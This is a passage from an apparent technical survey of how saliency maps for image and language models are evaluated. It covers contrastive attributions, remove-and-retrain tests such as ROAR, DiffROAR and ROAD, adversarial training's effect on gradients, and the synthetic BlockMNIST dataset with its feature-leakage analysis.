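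With more than two classes, someone has to choose the alternative. Wang and Wang compare three choices:

- Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all the other classes.
- Max contrast subtracts the map of the strongest rival.
- Weighted contrast subtracts all the other maps in proportion to their softmax shares, which gives the gradient of the probability up to a common factor.

The shift affects none of the three, because the subtracted weights sum to 1. On photographs from CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang nevertheless found that mean contrast produces almost the same Grad-CAM maps as the ordinary method. They explain that positive and negative maps cancel in the average. The zero-sum training of the last layer would have the same effect, because if the classes' weights average to nearly zero, mean contrast subtracts almost nothing.

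Max contrast compares two classes precisely but ignores the rest, and its maps for the top two classes are exact opposites. The gradient of the probability accounts for every other class. In one photograph, the bird's head supported both the model's first choice, "groove-billed ani", and its third, "shiny cowbird", but only the weighted map showed that the head supported the cowbird more.

The choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability is often accidental. Wang and Wang note that Integrated Gradients was designed to explain the probability, but PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax, so popular explanation libraries apply the method to the logit. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) explicitly addresses the question "Why P, rather than Q?" with maps that combine Grad-CAM's weighting of feature maps with gradients of a loss.

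### Subtracting two relevance maps

Methods that pass relevance backwards by rules other than the derivative used contrast earlier. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) send a signal down from the chosen class, and each unit divides its share among the lower units that excited it. To make the maps more discriminative, they add an opposing signal by negating the class's weights in the last layer. They propagate both signals in a single backward pass, and the final map is the difference between the two.

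Subtraction helps because this rule makes the maps for all classes converge. After five layers of the earlier two-unit example, the difference between the maps for classes A and B is about (0.002, −0.002), which still separates the classes but is only about 1/400 of its initial size. The contrastive map magnifies this small difference. Subtraction also explains why this method highlighted arbitrary regions for absent classes in Selvaraju and colleagues' pointing game, since subtracting one map from a different map with the same total always leaves a positive value somewhere.

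Gu and colleagues adapted the idea to LRP and called the result contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (CLRP). They build the opposite of a class in one of two ways. CLRP1 divides the class's score equally among all the other classes and propagates it from there. CLRP2 negates the class's last-layer weights, as Zhang and colleagues do. Both subtract the opposite's map from the class's map and set negative values to zero. LRP preserves the total score, so the two maps are already on the same scale. This avoids the need for normalising, which a single noisy pixel could distort.

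On photographs containing both zebras and elephants, LRP with VGG-16 marked both animals for either class, while CLRP marked only the animal that matched the class. For a numerical test, Gu and colleagues covered a 9×9-pixel patch at the highest point of each map with the dataset's average values and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell. They averaged this drop over the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

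| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Input gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Contrast improved LRP by at least 25% on AlexNet but by about 5% or less on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation beat every other method. Since guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class, this test can't be measuring whether a map separates classes. The test also has the fault that Srinivas and Fleuret describe, because it measures one class's activation rather than how far it exceeds those of the other classes.

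They also ran a stricter pointing game, in which every pixel left after thresholding the map had to fall inside the object's box. CLRP consistently beat LRP, although on VGG-16, guided backpropagation again did better when only the brightest pixels remained.

CLRP removes much of what the classes share, but adding the same term to every logit can still change its scores, because subtracting two relevance maps is not quite the same as explaining the difference between two logits. Suppose two activations, a and b, both equal 1, and the last layer computes 2a for class A and b for class B. For class A, CLRP1 assigns a score of 2 to a. Adding a to both logits makes them 3a and a + b, which does not change the probabilities. LRP now assigns 3 to a for class A and splits the opposing score of 3 equally between a and b, so CLRP1's score for a falls to 1.5, even though the logit difference is still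 2a − b.

### Birds, aircraft and apple pie

Such changes do not affect the weighted contrast. Wang and Wang tested it on five datasets of closely related classes, where shared features matter most. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on each dataset, then blurred everything in the images except the regions that a Grad-CAM map (without its final ReLU) marked as favouring the network's second choice. Eriksson and colleagues later repeated this test on birds. The table gives the second choice's average share of the top two classes' combined probability.

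| Collection | Before blurring | Logit map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 |

Keeping only the regions marked as evidence against the second choice should lower that class's share. The share fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 with the contrastive map, but with the logit map it rose in all five collections, to between 0.32 and 0.42. The rise may have occurred simply because blurring most of the object pushed the two classes towards a tie, but a map of evidence against a class should still lower that class's share.

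For one photograph of a black-footed albatross, the network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "albatross" 0.221. When Wang and Wang blurred the pixels that the albatross's logit map scored negatively, the probability of "albatross" fell below 0.05. When they instead blurred the pixels that the contrastive map scored negatively, it rose to 0.835.

Eriksson and colleagues found these results unsurprising, since the method explains the same probability that the test measures. That objection is weaker here than for tiny steps along the gradient, because blurring much of a photograph is a large change, and gradients are only reliable for small ones. More usefully, they also tested photographs with one dominant class, which Wang and Wang had left out. When the second choice had a probability below 0.1, keeping the regions that favoured the first choice left the first choice's share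 at 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the contrastive map. The contrastive map was still better at finding evidence against the class (0.351, against 0.442 for the logit map). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the maps for the many unlikely classes cancel out in the weighted sum. So when a prediction is confident, a user who wants to know why the network did not predict a particular class has to name that class and explain the difference between it and the predicted one.

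These blurring tests measure how a map's regions affect the choice between two classes, so they come closest to measuring predictive relevance. They don't measure class localisation, and Wang and Wang say logit maps are better at locating objects. A contrastive map may correctly ignore most of the albatross if the fulmar has the same features.

### Why this word and not that one

A language model has a separate logit for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Many of these tokens share requirements, such as being a verb, so shared features are a bigger problem than for photographs. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary gradient-times-input map usually scores the last word highest, because "from" calls for a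 verb ending in "-ing". That doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than another such verb. A contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

They made three methods contrastive by subtracting the alternative word's output from the chosen word's. The methods were the length of the gradient, gradient times input, and erasure, which removes one input word at a time. They tested these on sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where a known earlier word (here, "Katherine") determines which is correct. Their score averages 1 divided by the rank of that earlier word in the map, so a perfect score is 1. These are some of the results for gradient times input on GPT-2.

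| Grammatical rule | Average distance to the deciding word | Random | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Herself" or "himself" | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Verb agreement with a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Verb agreement, regular plural | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| "This mouse" or "this mice" | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Contrast helps when the deciding word is farther back, and Yin and Neubig found that the benefit generally grew with distance. Contrast can hurt when the deciding word comes immediately before the prediction. Ordinary maps tend to favour the last word regardless of which word matters, so they score well when the last word is the deciding one.

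Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, collecting 800 answers for each condition. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. With erasure, they were right 63.1% of the time with the ordinary version and 64.6% with the contrastive one. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between students and between word pairs, the advantage of contrast was right at the threshold of significance (p = 0.050). If the answers were independent, the standard error of each comparison would be about 2.4 points, larger than the gain from contrast. When GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, accuracy was only 52.3% even with contrast, so the students seem to have relied mainly on knowing the right word.

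In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move from single sentences to the mistakes that models make on standard benchmarks. They use AttnLRP to explain the logit of a wrong token minus that of a correct one. Four language models proposed the earliest wrong token in each answer, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The replacement token had to put the model back on a correct course, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

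| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Tasks for agents (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about a fifth of the failures passed these filters. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method gives informative signals in some of the cases they analysed, but not all. Their models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, and larger models may fail in different ways. The low yield shows a limit of contrast, which needs a definite alternative. Many failures don't come down to one wrong word with one right replacement.

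Naming the alternative also does not settle which inputs the explanation should cover. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) discusses a model that produces the word "noir". The words the model has already written are inputs to the next prediction and may rightly get high scores. But if a user asks which word of the prompt accounts for the meaning of "noir", the answer is "black". The paper uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating scores on the model's earlier words as an answer to that question.

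### A difference is still a derivative

Subtracting one logit from another removes what they share, but the gradient of the difference still describes only very small changes to the input. Srinivas and Fleuret show how uninformative a gradient can be by adding a tiny, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε, but can change its slope by as much as m × ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 100. Adding the same wave to only one of two logits would affect their difference in the same way, because subtraction would not cancel the wave.

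Saturation remains a problem too, especially for a probability, whose gradient also shrinks as the network becomes more certain.

Contrast also does not fix a poor underlying method. When Eriksson and colleagues applied contrastive Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, most of the maps seemed unrelated to the picture. They got much better maps by tracing attention back through the layers, and contrast then added detail. Integrated Gradients would also limit the wave's effect, since its scores add up to the change in the output. With a single input, a wave of height ε could change its score by at most 2ε.

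## Retraining on the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels

Researchers usually test whether pixels matter to a network's predictions by deleting them and measuring how much its accuracy falls. The result is ambiguous. As Sundararajan and colleagues objected, accuracy may fall only because the altered images are unlike the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still held most of the information about the label, and more than four fifths of the drop came from their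 unfamiliar look.

### Remove-and-retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore included retraining in their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). For each saliency method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test picture and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on the altered pictures for each setting. A better ranking should make the new networks' accuracy fall faster as more pixels are replaced.

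They tested 18 methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They also included two controls that don't use the network, a random ranking and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector).

| Ranking | Compared with a random ranking |
|---|---|
| Input gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients | Worse for every fraction removed |
| The same three, averaged with SmoothGrad | Worse |
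| The same three, with each score squared | Slightly better |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (squares the noisy scores before averaging) | Far better |
| VarGrad (variance of the noisy scores) | Far better |

The three basic methods did no better than the Sobel filter either. They also performed similarly to one another. With 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three differed by only 3.62 percentage points on ImageNet.

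Much of this failure seems to come from the signs of the scores. Squaring changes the order of a list only if some of its numbers are negative, so the original rankings apparently kept the signs. A pixel with a strongly negative derivative then ranks last, although changing it affects the logit as much as changing a pixel with a strongly positive one. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, a 2025 critique of the test, similarly argues that pixels with negative scores often lie on the object and reveal what it is after the top-ranked pixels are removed. This would also explain why the three basic methods fell furthest behind the random ranking at 90%, when only the most negative pixels remained. The finding that gradients are worse than random therefore does not apply to maps of absolute values like those of Simonyan and colleagues, which did slightly better than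 random.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are almost the same method, because the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, and the average gradient is often small. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture. Removing scattered pixels does little damage to a photograph because neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the test favours methods that highlight compact regions. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) fits this pattern, as Grad-CAM and the paper's own pruning methods clearly beat the others on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. That comparison took 120 training runs, too many to repeat on ImageNet.

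### The top of the ranking against the bottom

ROAR removes only the top-ranked pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, wanted to test the assumption behind gradient maps more directly. It says that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. Their score, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of the ranking:

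DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

Each accuracy stands for the best that a given network design could achieve on such pictures, which they estimate in four steps:

1. Train a network on the original pictures and rank the pixels of each picture by the absolute value of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Select the top k% and the bottom k% of the pixels in each picture.
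3. Make two versions of the training and test sets, one with only the top pixels and one with only the bottom pixels, and set everything else to zero.
4. Train new networks of the same design on each version and subtract their test accuracies.

Shah and colleagues averaged the score over five runs and used values of k from 5% to 100%. A random ranking scores 0 on average. Above 50%, the two selections overlap (at 80%, they share 60% of the image's pixels), and at 100% they are identical, so every ranking scores 0. Small values of k therefore separate good rankings from bad ones best.

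They tested multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks of fully connected layers, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion MNIST. They tested ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with 80,000 photographs grouped into ten broad classes. They also trained adversarial versions of each network on pictures altered to fool it. The perturbation budget limits how much this training may alter a picture.

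| Network and data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, SVHN | Positive for all k below 100% | Positive and higher |
| MLP, Fashion MNIST | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

So for the standard ResNets, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. On all four datasets, the adversarially trained networks scored higher with a larger perturbation budget. For one adversarially trained MLP on SVHN, retraining on the top 5% of pixels gave about 40 points more accuracy than retraining on the bottom 5%.

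Three other convolutional networks gave less extreme results. At k = 20%, the standard versions all scored close to zero, with about −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG11. Adversarial training raised all three scores to about 15.

Changing the learning rate, momentum or weight decay during retraining did not alter these findings. Without retraining, however, the standard MLPs also got positive scores, including on Fashion MNIST.

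### A term shared by all classes is not the cause

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with gradients of the training loss, and the standard ResNets still scored below zero when k was under 30%. A term shared by every class's logit, of the kind Srinivas and Fleuret described, could push useless pixels to the top of the ranking, but this result shows that it is not the main reason for the negative scores.

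The loss for a picture is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so any term shared by all the logits cancels. When the network's prediction is correct, the gradient of this loss equals the weighted contrastive explanation multiplied by −(1 − p). That factor is the same for every pixel, so the two maps rank pixels by absolute value in the same order. Making the input gradient contrastive therefore does not give it predictive relevance in these networks.

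The evidence on signed gradients is less clear. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the derivative multiplied by the sign of the pixel's value. On CIFAR-10, this improved the standard ResNet-18's scores for k below 50%, though the adversarially trained network still did better. The introduction to the paper's appendix says signed gradients fail for both kinds of network, but the adversarially trained MLPs have positive scores for every k below 100% in the appendix's detailed results.

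Shah and colleagues attribute the failure of standard gradients to feature leakage, in which the map for one picture also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other pictures.

### The retrained network is a different network

Both tests train a new network and use its accuracy to judge a saliency map of the original network. Hooker and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because, if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative for the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were useless or other pixels carried the same information.

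Hooker and colleagues checked the retraining test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label. A shared source of noise affected all 16. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. The original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed. They count this as a success for retraining.

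But the original model may have needed the uninformative features to cancel the noise. A smaller example shows how. Suppose z determines the label, n is noise, and the data has three features:

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = z + 2n, x₃ = n

If each feature also has a little noise of its own, the best linear model is close to x₁ − x₃, which equals z. Removing x₃ leaves that model with z + n, and its accuracy falls. A retrained model can compute 2x₁ − x₂ instead, which also equals z. The retrained model's accuracy correctly shows that x₃ isn't needed to find the label, but the original model did depend on x₃.

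This objection is serious if we want to know what the original network used, but much less so if we only want to know which pixels help predict the class. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about the original network assume that retrained networks learn the same features. They cite evidence that networks of the same design often learn similar features, but those networks were trained on the same pictures, not on pictures with most pixels missing.

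Redundant features are a further problem for both tests. If every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, any single feature is enough to predict the label, and every ranking has a DiffROAR of 0. Redundancy can therefore hide the fact that a ranking is good, but it can't by itself produce the ResNets' negative scores.

### What the mask reveals

Retraining gets the network used to holes in the pictures, but it also lets the network learn from the holes' shape and position. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to report whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect saliency map highlights the object, and ROAR removes it. The hole is on the same side as the object was, so a retrained network can still answer correctly. Its accuracy does not fall,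 so the perfect map gets a bad score.

They describe this with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered picture, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the altered picture, which limits the retrained network's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add to the altered picture. If all the removed pixels have one recognisable value, the altered picture already shows the mask, so the third term is zero and all the mask's information about the class counts towards the result.

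Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values from the CIFAR-10 images. With masks from Integrated Gradients averaged by SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

To hide the mask, they replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and added a little noise. They then compared eight methods by removing either the most or the least important pixels first. With a fixed replacement colour, the two orders produced unrelated rankings of the methods (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the neighbour averages, the correlation rose to 0.61.

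The new replacement also changed SmoothGrad's ranking. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four versions with the fixed colour but first with the neighbour averages. The squared and variance versions, which had done well for Hooker and colleagues, ranked third and fourth with the neighbour averages. Part of the 2018 ranking of methods may therefore reflect information revealed by the masks, although the two studies used different photographs and networks.

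Retraining also became largely unnecessary. With neighbour averages, the rankings of the methods with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Rong and colleagues call this version remove-and-debias (ROAD).

### How far the mask problem affects DiffROAR

Rong and colleagues did not test DiffROAR or the plain input gradient, but DiffROAR has the same problem because it sets the missing pixels to zero. A revealing mask can raise a method's DiffROAR score. If the top 5% of pixels trace the outline of a face, their positions alone may be enough to recognise it. This may explain some of the high scores of adversarially trained networks at small k. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they used random noise instead of zeros, but a network can probably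 recognise isolated noisy pixels too.

At k = 50%, however, the two masks are exact opposites, so they contain the same information about the class. Any difference in accuracy should then come mainly from the pixel values, unless one mask is easier for a network to learn from than the other. The adversarially trained networks still score above zero at k = 50%, so the masks probably do not explain all of their advantage. The standard ResNets score below zero only when k is under 40%, where the masks may contribute to the result.

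An edge detector might get a positive DiffROAR even if the masks caused no problem. Shah and colleagues compared their results with a random ranking and the gradients of a linear model, but they did not include an edge filter, which Hooker and colleagues had used.

Researchers still haven't agreed on a replacement for these tests. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes choosing which patches to delete independently of the picture and its class, so that the mask contains no information about the class. The 2025 critique of ROAR objects to changing the replacement colour, because many methods explain a picture relative to a particular baseline. For example, if Integrated Gradients measures importance relative to black, replacing pixels with an average of their neighbours tests something else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still considers retraining one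 of the more defensible tests.

### How adversarial training changes the gradient

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with no processing except clipping and scaling. The maps from standard networks looked like noise, while those from adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people would notice. The team judged the maps by eye and called these experiments exploratory.

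Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the average of

max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ within the budget ε

At each training step, the computer searches for a small change to a picture that raises the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. Tsipras and colleagues reason that people ignore such small changes, so a network that learns to ignore them will rely on features more like the ones people use.

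For small budgets, a short calculation shows the effect on the gradient. If ε limits the change to each pixel, the worst change moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss then becomes approximately

L(x, y) + ε × (the sum of the absolute values of ∂L/∂xᵢ)

With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.08. To keep this increase small, training has to shrink the derivatives. A penalty on absolute values also pushes small, unneeded derivatives to zero, while a penalty on squares hardly affects them once they are small. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this difference to explain why the maps have so few bright pixels, and its experiments confirm that adversarial training lowers the average sum of absolute derivatives.

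A sparse map can have low predictive relevance, because the few pixels left in it could be the wrong ones. In the paper's ImageNet examples, the maps seem to become sparser as the budget shrinks towards zero, whereas Shah and colleagues' scores rose as the budget grew.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers resist the arbitrary changes Srinivas and Fleuret described, because the training attack uses those gradients. This does not hold for logit gradients, because adding the same function to every logit leaves the loss unchanged even on the altered pictures. The worst-case loss therefore stays the same, and adversarial training does not prevent such a term, although Shah and colleagues' results suggest that such a term did not dominate in their networks.

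### Changes that lead to other plausible pictures

The penalty applies equally to all pixels, so it doesn't explain why the remaining gradient should fall on informative ones. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation. Most arrays of pixels look like static, and plausible photographs occupy only a small part of the space of all arrays. This part is called the data manifold. A small change to a photograph can keep it on the manifold, such as making a dog's ear slightly longer, or move it off, such as adding speckles.

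A network is off-manifold robust if off-manifold changes to its input change its output little, relative to changes in general. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold. For example, if the gradient has a length of 3 along the manifold and 1 at right angles to it, the right-angled part accounts for 1/(9 + 1), or a tenth, of the squared length, and the off-manifold part of the noise causes a tenth of the expected squared change in the output. The theorem shows that these are two descriptions of the same property, but it doesn't explain why training would produce that property.

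Their answer to that is an informal argument about a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so the penalised loss is

L + λ × (squared length along the manifold) + λ × (squared length off the manifold)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training pictures all lie on the manifold, and the network has to respond to differences between them to classify them. Shrinking the first part of the gradient therefore raises L, while shrinking the second costs nothing. As λ grows, the off-manifold part should disappear first.

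A gradient along the manifold could still highlight the background, so Srinivas and colleagues divide each picture into a signal, which carries the information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of the label. They prove that the best possible classifier has a nonzero gradient only on the signal, and they suggest that adversarially trained networks come close to this. The division does not always exist, because when there are many varied classes, the background often gives some information about the label. Even the best classifier's gradient may then highlight the whole picture.

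They tested the account on CIFAR-10 by training ResNet-18 networks with several robustness methods at different strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate which changes stayed on the manifold.

| Strength of the robust training | Response to changes off the manifold | Response to changes along it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Moderate | High |
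| Intermediate | Low | About the same | Still high |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falling steeply |

The gradients looked most like natural image features at intermediate strengths. The researchers measured this by comparing the gradients with those from a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned which changes make a picture more typical of its class. The result supports the off-manifold account, but as with Srinivas and Fleuret's implicit density model, features typical of a class need not distinguish it from other classes.

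A second experiment tests predictive relevance more directly. Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" as a distractor to pictures of handwritten digits, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. Both the standard and the adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the adversarially trained one.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that the gradients of robust networks with different designs resemble one another and the input image, mostly along its edges. Networks trained with a penalty on the length of the gradient have similar maps. Clearer maps therefore do not require training on adversarial examples, and some of their clarity may come from edge detection.

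### The cost in accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can help when there are few training pictures, most clearly with handwritten digits. With full datasets, it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, and larger budgets lowered it further. They explain the loss with an artificial task that has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each almost pure noise, averaging slightly above zero for one class and slightly below for the other.

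With 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by only 0.06 reverses the sign of its mean, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

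The same task shows how a correct gradient can have a negative DiffROAR. The averaging classifier has zero gradient on the strong feature, which therefore ranks last, while for the robust classifier it ranks first. If ties among the weak features are broken at random, the best retrained classifiers have the following accuracies.

| Features kept | With the strong feature | Without it | DiffROAR, averaging classifier | DiffROAR, robust classifier |
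|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 75% | −20 points | +20 points |
| 50% | 99% | 98% | −1 point | +1 point |

Both gradients describe their own classifiers exactly. The scores differ because the averaging classifier relies on many features that are useful only together, so they help less when only 5% of them are kept. Standard ResNets may score below zero partly for this reason. This is a stronger form of the objection that the retrained network is not the one being explained. The example is extreme, since a classifier that weighted all the features optimally would give the strong feature about 50 times the weight of any weak one, and its gradient would rank the strong feature first.

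Adversarial training also takes much more computation, because each training step includes a search for the worst change to the picture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by using ordinary training and steering the weights towards regions where small changes to them hardly affect the loss. This makes maps more stable when the picture changes slightly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing of the feature maps. As Shah and colleagues point out, stability is a separate goal from predictive relevance, since a map that is the same for every picture is perfectly stable but explains nothing.

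One network's gradient cannot explain another's decisions, so getting the clearer map also means replacing a standard network already in use and accepting lower accuracy.

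## Images where the informative region is known

Nobody knows for certain which pixels of an ordinary photograph a network uses, so retraining tests estimate this from the accuracy of other networks. Researchers have therefore also made images in which they decide where the information about the class lies. A good map should give that region its highest scores. Tests with these images mostly measure predictive relevance, and they don't check whether the map changes with the class.

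### A digit and a patch

Shah and colleagues made BlockMNIST, a dataset of images that each consist of two 28×28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch of straight lines, which is unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The patch represents the background of a photograph, which often has edges like those of the object.

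They trained standard and adversarially trained versions of an MLP and a ResNet-18, which reached 99.99% accuracy on new pictures. Blanking the patch's block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the standard networks' input gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The share of top-ranked pixels in the patch's block confirmed the difference. The result was the same for other pairs of digits and for a version with all ten digits.

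Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage. The network has to look for a digit in both blocks, so the gradient for a picture with the digit at the top also highlights the bottom, where the digit appears in other pictures. To test this, they trained standard networks on BlockMNIST-Top, which always has the digit at the top. The gradients of these networks highlighted the digit but not the patch. Since the patch was the same in both datasets, its edges alone can't explain the earlier highlighting. The gradients also don't seem to be left over from the random starting weights. On four ordinary image datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

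### Ten coordinates

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about feature leakage on a simpler dataset. In the simplest version of this dataset, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The remaining nine are 0, so the last five never carry any information.

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. The argument has three steps:

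1. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier. With the size of the weights fixed, this is a classifier whose smallest score in favour of the correct class is as large as possible.
2. For this dataset, one such classifier needs only two kinds of hidden unit. If s is the sum of the first five coordinates, its score is ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), multiplied by a constant.
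3. This score depends on the input only through s, and the first five coordinates all count equally towards s. The gradient therefore has the same size on all five and is zero on the last five.

Suppose the third coordinate is +1. Then s is 1 and the score is 2. The gradient is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), although only the third coordinate carries the label. The gradient would be the same if the first coordinate carried the label.

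The best classifier shares its units across coordinates because a unit that adds up all five helps with every input, while a unit for one coordinate helps with only a fifth of inputs. If each unit's weights have length 1, the shared design has a margin of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the best design with separate units for each coordinate.

The theorem shows that a maximum-margin classifier with this gradient exists, but not that it is the only one, so training might end at another with the same margin. However, when Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on this dataset, the gradients did put equal weight on all five coordinates. The theorem does not cover deeper networks.

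Between s = −1 and s = 1, the classifier's score is 2s, so its gradient is the same for every input, as in a linear model. The network could have learned a function whose gradient singles out the coordinate with the label, but it didn't need one to achieve a large margin. It would need one to resist attack. Changing each of the first five coordinates by 0.35 can take s from 1 to −0.75 and reverse the answer, and networks trained against changes of that size had gradients that clearly singled out the right coordinate.

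### What mattered and what would matter

The gradient in the ten-coordinate example is correct because raising the first coordinate slightly would change the score as much as raising the third. In BlockMNIST, the highlighting on the patch's block likewise suggests that digit-like changes there would affect the score.

BlockMNIST-Top supports this interpretation. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom, the accuracy of networks trained on that dataset fell to about 55%, barely above guessing. These networks had not learned to recognize digits at the bottom, and their gradients were dark there. In both datasets, then, the gradient highlights the places where a digit would make a difference. It is a mistake to read it as a map of what mattered in a particular image. Shah and colleagues accept that the highlighting seems natural in hindsight, but warn that users want to know what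 mattered and could conclude that the highlighted patch was highly relevant.

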